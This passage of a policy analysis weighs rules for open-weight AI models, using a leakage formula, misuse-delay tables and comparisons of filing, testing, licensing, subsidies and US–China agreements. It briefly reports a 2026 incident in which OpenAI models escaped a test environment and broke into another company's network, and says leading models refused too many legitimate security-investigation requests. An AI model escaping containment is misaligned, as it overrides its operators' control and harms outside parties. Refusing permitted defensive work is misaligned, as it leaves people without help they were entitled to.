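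If Chinese developers replace American ones, k is probably above 1 for accidents, but nobody knows by how much. DeepSeek's agents did poorly in American government tests, which suggests a higher k, but a failure rate doesn't measure harm. Less careful testing is another sign. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of OpenAI's gpt-oss release without presenting comparable evaluations, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* But foreign developers' habits can change, as Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 suggests.

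The least certain input is s, because there is no well-documented case of a legal duty changing a release. For open models, the benefit may also shrink after release. Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards.

A badly targeted rule could even make s negative. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a formal model in which one company creates a general-purpose AI model and specialists adapt it. A weak safety standard that binds only the specialists can make the final product less safe than having no standard at all, probably because the first company can leave more of the safety work to them. Regulating both the company and the specialists avoids this. The result is theoretical, but the same problem could arise under any law that binds the businesses using a foreign open model but not the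 laboratory that made it.

### When misuse depends on the most dangerous model

Adding up harms works reasonably well for accidents, because every careless model in use can hurt the people who rely on it, but it works badly for deliberate misuse. An attacker needs only one model and can pick the best, so the danger depends mainly on the most dangerous model that anyone can download. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI partly reasoned this way about gpt-oss. They gave more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases to what the model would add to existing technology, because a developer can do little about an open model after release.

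Suppose a country's developers are g months ahead of foreign open-model developers in some dangerous ability, and a rule delays the country's open releases by d months. The rule then delays public access to that ability by d or g months, whichever is smaller. If the country's developers are behind, the rule doesn't delay public access.

| Leader in open models | Delay for American developers | Delay for Chinese developers | Delay before anyone can download the ability |
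|---|---|---|---|
| China, by 3 months | 1 month | None | None |
| China, by 3 months | 6 months | None | None |
| United States, by 3 months | 1 month | None | 1 month |
| United States, by 3 months | 6 months | None | 3 months |
| Either country | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |

By Raschka's figures, the best Chinese open model was 84 days ahead of the best American one on December 3, 2026, so the first two rows describe the current situation for general ability. An American rule on American developers would do little to prevent misuse now. It would matter much more if American developers regained the lead, or if one of them led in a single dangerous field such as biology.

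In the fourth row, the rule holds American developers back for six months but delays the worldwide release of equally capable open models by only three. For the other three months, the leading open model is foreign. If the American lead is three months, a test that takes three weeks uses only part of it, but a license that takes a year holds developers back for nine months after the delay has stopped helping to prevent misuse.

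The same reasoning weakens the critics' case. A rule that drives out a developer who is behind doesn't increase the danger of misuse, because attackers already have a better model. The danger would increase only if the developer then published something abroad that was more dangerous than anything else available.

Attackers also care about price, so the second-best model still matters to some extent. In July 2026, AISI compared the cost of attempting its simulated network attack with different models, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt. An attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. At those prices, 10,000 attempts would cost about $850,000 with Opus and $12,000 with DeepSeek. Someone attacking thousands of poorly defended targets might well choose the weaker model.

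If every government excuses its own developers because an equally dangerous foreign model exists, none will act. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends deciding how much risk is tolerable before comparing a new model with existing ones. It adds that better defenses can keep the extra risk from each release low.

Defenses work no matter where a model was made. Frank wants Congress to strengthen biosecurity directly, and argues that a would-be attacker still needs practical skill, a laboratory, materials and a way past the companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. If Frank is right, the models add little danger. Dario Amodei, writing for Anthropic, is much less confident that these obstacles will hold. He worries that capable models could help someone quickly turn viruses into weapons with widely available materials, while a defense would take years. Both views support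 better screening. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI companies have limited incentives to pay for such defenses because they bear only part of the harm when something goes wrong.

### Protective uses and safety research

Both calculations leave out the harm that open models prevent. The industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by Senator Schiff's office, describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network. That company had to investigate with an open Chinese model because leading American models refused too many of the necessary requests. The Chinese model reduced harm in this case, although the refusals came from the American models' safeguards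 and not directly from a law.

Protective uses can be added to the formula. Let b be the harm that the regulated models prevent, relative to the harm they cause, and suppose that foreign replacements protect people equally well. Protection is then lost only for activity that doesn't reappear anywhere, which adds b × e × (1 − L) to total harm. The break-even condition becomes

L × k < 1 + s(1 − e)/e − b(1 − L)

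If open models prevent half as much harm as they cause and half of the lost activity reappears abroad, the break-even point falls from 2.8 to 2.55 in the first case above and from 1.1 to 0.85 in the second. Users who switch to a foreign model can still defend themselves with it, a benefit of leakage that critics of regulation rarely mention.

If b is well above 1, open models do more good than harm, and driving them out can reduce safety even with no leakage. The letter's signatories seem to believe something like this about cybersecurity. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely that wide access will help attackers more than defenders. The balance of good and harm could easily differ between software and biology.

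Open weights also let outsiders study how models work. AISI says some of its safety research requires access to the weights, and Tse and colleagues make the same point about research on models' internal workings. Such research can make closed models safer too. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that private developers currently have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for open models, which makes outside work more valuable. Researchers can study a Chinese model if no American one is available, so a national rule hinders them less than it might appear to. But they can't use a Chinese model to check an American laboratory's claims about its own models.

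### When other countries copy the rule

A rule can also change what happens abroad. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the worldwide influence of EU rules the "Brussels effect". According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a global company subject to many regimes complies with the strictest, then lobbies other governments to adopt the same rules so that its competitors bear the cost too. India's data protection law, for example, took much of its vocabulary from the EU's.

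Early signs of this have appeared in AI. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. New York rewrote its law to resemble California's. Norms can also spread without a law. Z.ai helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, which draws on international scientific reports and recommends stricter warning thresholds for open models than for closed ones. A published framework gives outsiders something to check, though it doesn't prove that a laboratory follows it.

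Copying can outweigh leakage because it affects all the activity in the other country, not just the part that moved there. In the second case above, total harm rose by 16% of the original home harm. Suppose the foreign industry was already as large as the home industry and twice as harmful. If its government then copied the rule, the rule would only have to reduce the foreign industry's harm by about 6.5% to cancel the increase.

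Governments may also respond by loosening their rules to attract developers, and the American deregulation of January 2025 may have been an example. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* predicts that developing countries will choose a data regulation model mainly by what it costs to adopt. If the same is true of AI, a cheap filing duty will spread more easily than a testing system that needs expert staff. Countries can also copy a bad rule, and large companies may lobby for one because smaller competitors can't afford to comply with it.

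### Filing, testing and licensing compared

A government can require developers to file documents, have their models tested before release, or wait for permission to publish. The table applies the formula to each requirement, using illustrative inputs. It assumes displaced activity is twice as harmful, and that 90% of it reappears under a production-based rule but only 40% under a market-based one.

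| Design | Activity lost (e) | Cut in harm (s) | Break-even L × k | Change in harm, production-based | Change in harm, market-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing only, above a high threshold | 0.5% | 1% | 3.0 | −0.6% | −1.1% |
| Mandatory testing before release | 3% | 10% | 4.2 | −7.3% | −10.3% |
| Licensing | 50% | 30% | 1.3 | +25% | −25% |

A filing requirement does little to raise or lower safety. It gives almost no developer a reason to leave, so it can be worthwhile even if it prevents little harm. But it doesn't delay even the most dangerous model unless someone acts on the filing. A high threshold protects small developers, but *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns in a related context that cutoffs based on computing power or model size encourage companies to restructure to avoid them.

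Testing can reduce harm more, but its effect also depends more on how well the tests work. With the table's other inputs, production-based testing reduces total harm if it cuts harm among the remaining developers by more than about 2.5%. A superficial test that a careless company can easily pass might not reduce their harm by even that much.

Mandatory testing has supporters in both American parties. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy before release, with steep daily fines for violations (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). In May 2026, more than 60 people aligned with President Trump, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, urged the White House to require a review before release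 (Washington Examiner, *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*, 2026). Two months later, six House members from both parties proposed security audits by independent auditors that the Commerce Department would accredit (Reuters, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026).

The five senators who signed the letter from Senator Schiff's office want a permanent legal framework for evaluating leading models. They object to secret, case-by-case decisions rather than strict review, because they say such decisions push customers toward Chinese models that seem more predictable. Their evidence includes a Chinese laboratory on the US trade blacklist whose share price roughly doubled after the June 2026 order against Anthropic. That rise reflects investors' expectations, not how many users switched, but the senators' argument fits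 New York's experience with the BitLicense, where delay and uncertainty did more damage than the fee. They ask for public standards, a timetable for decisions and a way to appeal, all of which would reduce e without weakening the tests.

Licensing produces the most extreme results in the table because so much activity disappears. The production-based version is the worst of the six options, since most of the displaced work continues abroad with less care. The market-based version has the best result in the table, but much of its benefit comes from models that nobody offers anymore. If open models prevent as much harm as they cause, the lost protection turns the 25% fall into a 5% rise.

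Frank believes that licensing would effectively close all models, which puts e close to 100% in the formula. No open models would be left to improve, so harm would fall only if L × k were below 1. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner also rejects any need for federal permission to publish weights, and argues that countries wanting their own AI would build on Chinese models instead. Its author does accept a duty to disclose serious security incidents, so even some firm opponents of licensing support a kind of filing.

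Supporters of stronger powers reasonably reply that a test can't stop a dangerous release if the developer may ignore the result. Özcan and colleagues would open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be controlled, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. A narrower power could bring much of the same benefit. The government could set a short deadline for testing, let the release go ahead if the agency misses it, and block only a model that would give the public a dangerous new ability. Delaying such models helps most against misuse, and most developers would never face a refusal.

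### How well a market-based rule would work

The table's market-based figures depend on how much foreign activity the rule can reach. Developers can avoid a production-based rule simply by moving development abroad. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* warns of the same problem with taxes on data centers.

The EU wrote its AI Act to prevent companies from escaping it by moving abroad. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) quotes a passage of the Act's preamble that extends the law to companies outside the EU if they intend people in the EU to use their systems' output. This works for a foreign company that sells a service to European hospitals, but much less well for a laboratory that only gives away model files.

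MacCarthy thinks critics exaggerate this difficulty. He compares banning a dangerous open model with banning guns, which has worked in many countries even though some criminals keep theirs. A ban on models that fail their assessments would push them underground and make them unattractive to ordinary companies. This argument is convincing for accidents, since the ban would lower L among honest users, but less convincing for deliberate misuse. One hidden copy of a model can serve any number of criminals, whereas each would need a separate gun. If the ban left leakage (L) at 90%, the market-based results in the table would be no better than the production-based ones.

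### Safe harbors and subsidies

A government can also try to limit leakage by making regulated models more attractive. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 Manhattan Institute brief by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, proposes giving the leading laboratories a safe harbor from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. The laboratories want this protection so that they can cooperate against security threats. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation.

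The antitrust problem is plausible. Felstead (2025) argues that fear of prosecution may deter laboratories from testing models together and sharing safety information, even when cooperation would clearly help. The trade would also address a practical reason businesses choose Chinese models, which is that American open releases come too irregularly to plan around. A steady supply of tested American models would lower L in the formula.

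*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. Competitors legally allowed to discuss safety could also use the talks to agree on prices or slow each other's releases, so the exemption would have to be narrow. The trade would also give a company that has promised to publish a model, but would rather keep it closed, a reason to hope the model fails the evaluation. The evaluators would therefore have to be independent enough to resist pressure either to pass or to fail a model.

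In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) proposes paying developers instead. The government would set performance and safety criteria in advance and pay any American laboratory that delivered an open model meeting them. Hedlin estimates this would cost tens of billions of dollars. A subsidy gives developers no reason to move abroad, and it could fund better safeguards that foreign developers might then copy.

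How subsidizing American open models affects misuse depends on how capable they become. They could catch up with Chinese open models without giving attackers anything new. If they overtook the Chinese models, they would become the most dangerous models available, unless their safeguards could withstand deliberate attempts to remove them, which current methods achieve only partly. The safety criteria would therefore matter more as the subsidized models improved.

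### Equal treatment of open and closed models

MacCarthy and Amodei both want the same testing requirement for open and closed models. Amodei would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, and use the tests to determine whether open models are more dangerous. The reported exclusion of open models from the federal program might encourage developers to publish weights just to avoid a review, and equal treatment would remove that incentive. But the same rule can still favor one kind of developer. For example, a closed developer can easily comply with a duty to switch off a faulty model, but an open developer can't comply at all. A fair rule would require the same evidence about danger from both, but let them meet that requirement in different ways.

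Equal treatment of foreign and domestic models is just as important for leakage. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that the Trump administration was concerned about models from Chinese companies, not open models as such. A rule based on origin would approve a carelessly developed American model and reject a carefully developed Chinese one, so it would give Chinese laboratories no reason to become more careful. The same safety test for all models would give them a reason, at least if they want American business customers. MacCarthy adds that making safety compliance a condition of access to the American market would strengthen the government's position in talks with China.

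### Recognizing tests from other countries

A developer that has to pass a separate test in every country faces repeated costs and delays, as drug companies did under Europe's old clinical trial rules. If five countries each took 30 days and tested one after another, the model's release would be delayed by 150 days, which is longer than a three-month lead. If the countries accepted each other's results, the delay would be only 30 days.

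Joint testing has begun on a small scale. The Decoder reports that the British and American institutes evaluated Kimi K3 together, using a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark built on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code. But agreeing on a benchmark is easier than accepting another government's decision about a release, and the secrecy of the American program is an obstacle. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, points out that allies can't see the benchmarks and so don't know what counts as safe. It also doubts that the US government has the expertise to run all the evaluations alone.

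Mutual recognition of tests could create a new kind of leakage. If every country accepts every other country's tests, developers will go to the easiest tester. To prevent this, governments would have to agree on minimum standards and keep the right to repeat a test. Repeating a test is easier for an open model than for a closed one because any government can download the weights, but once the weights are available, it is too late to stop the release.

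### International agreement

An agreement between the countries that produce the leading open models would solve the problem most directly. If the United States and China both required a month of testing, the most dangerous open model would be released a month later, whichever country was ahead. A developer could still move to a third country, but it would need enough advanced chips and staff there to train a leading model, and few countries have both.

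Amodei thinks limited cooperation between the United States and China on biological weapons may be possible because China would also suffer from an attack. MacCarthy notes that the two countries already cooperate against online scam centers and child abuse networks, and suggests starting with narrow technical problems. Hedlin argues that an agreement would be easier if both countries had leading open models, since each would give up something comparable. Otherwise, China might see an American proposal as an attempt to hold back its industry. Hedlin also notes that the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union during a more hostile period.

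Governments could check compliance more easily for open models than for most weapons. Weights are published openly, so each side would quickly notice a release that had skipped the agreed tests, and could examine the weights to check the reported results. Neither side could reverse a release, so the agreement would depend on the threat of consequences. It also wouldn't cover models that a government trains in secret and never publishes, which Amodei considers the greater danger. A treaty on testing before release could therefore work for open models without settling the wider competition between the two countries.
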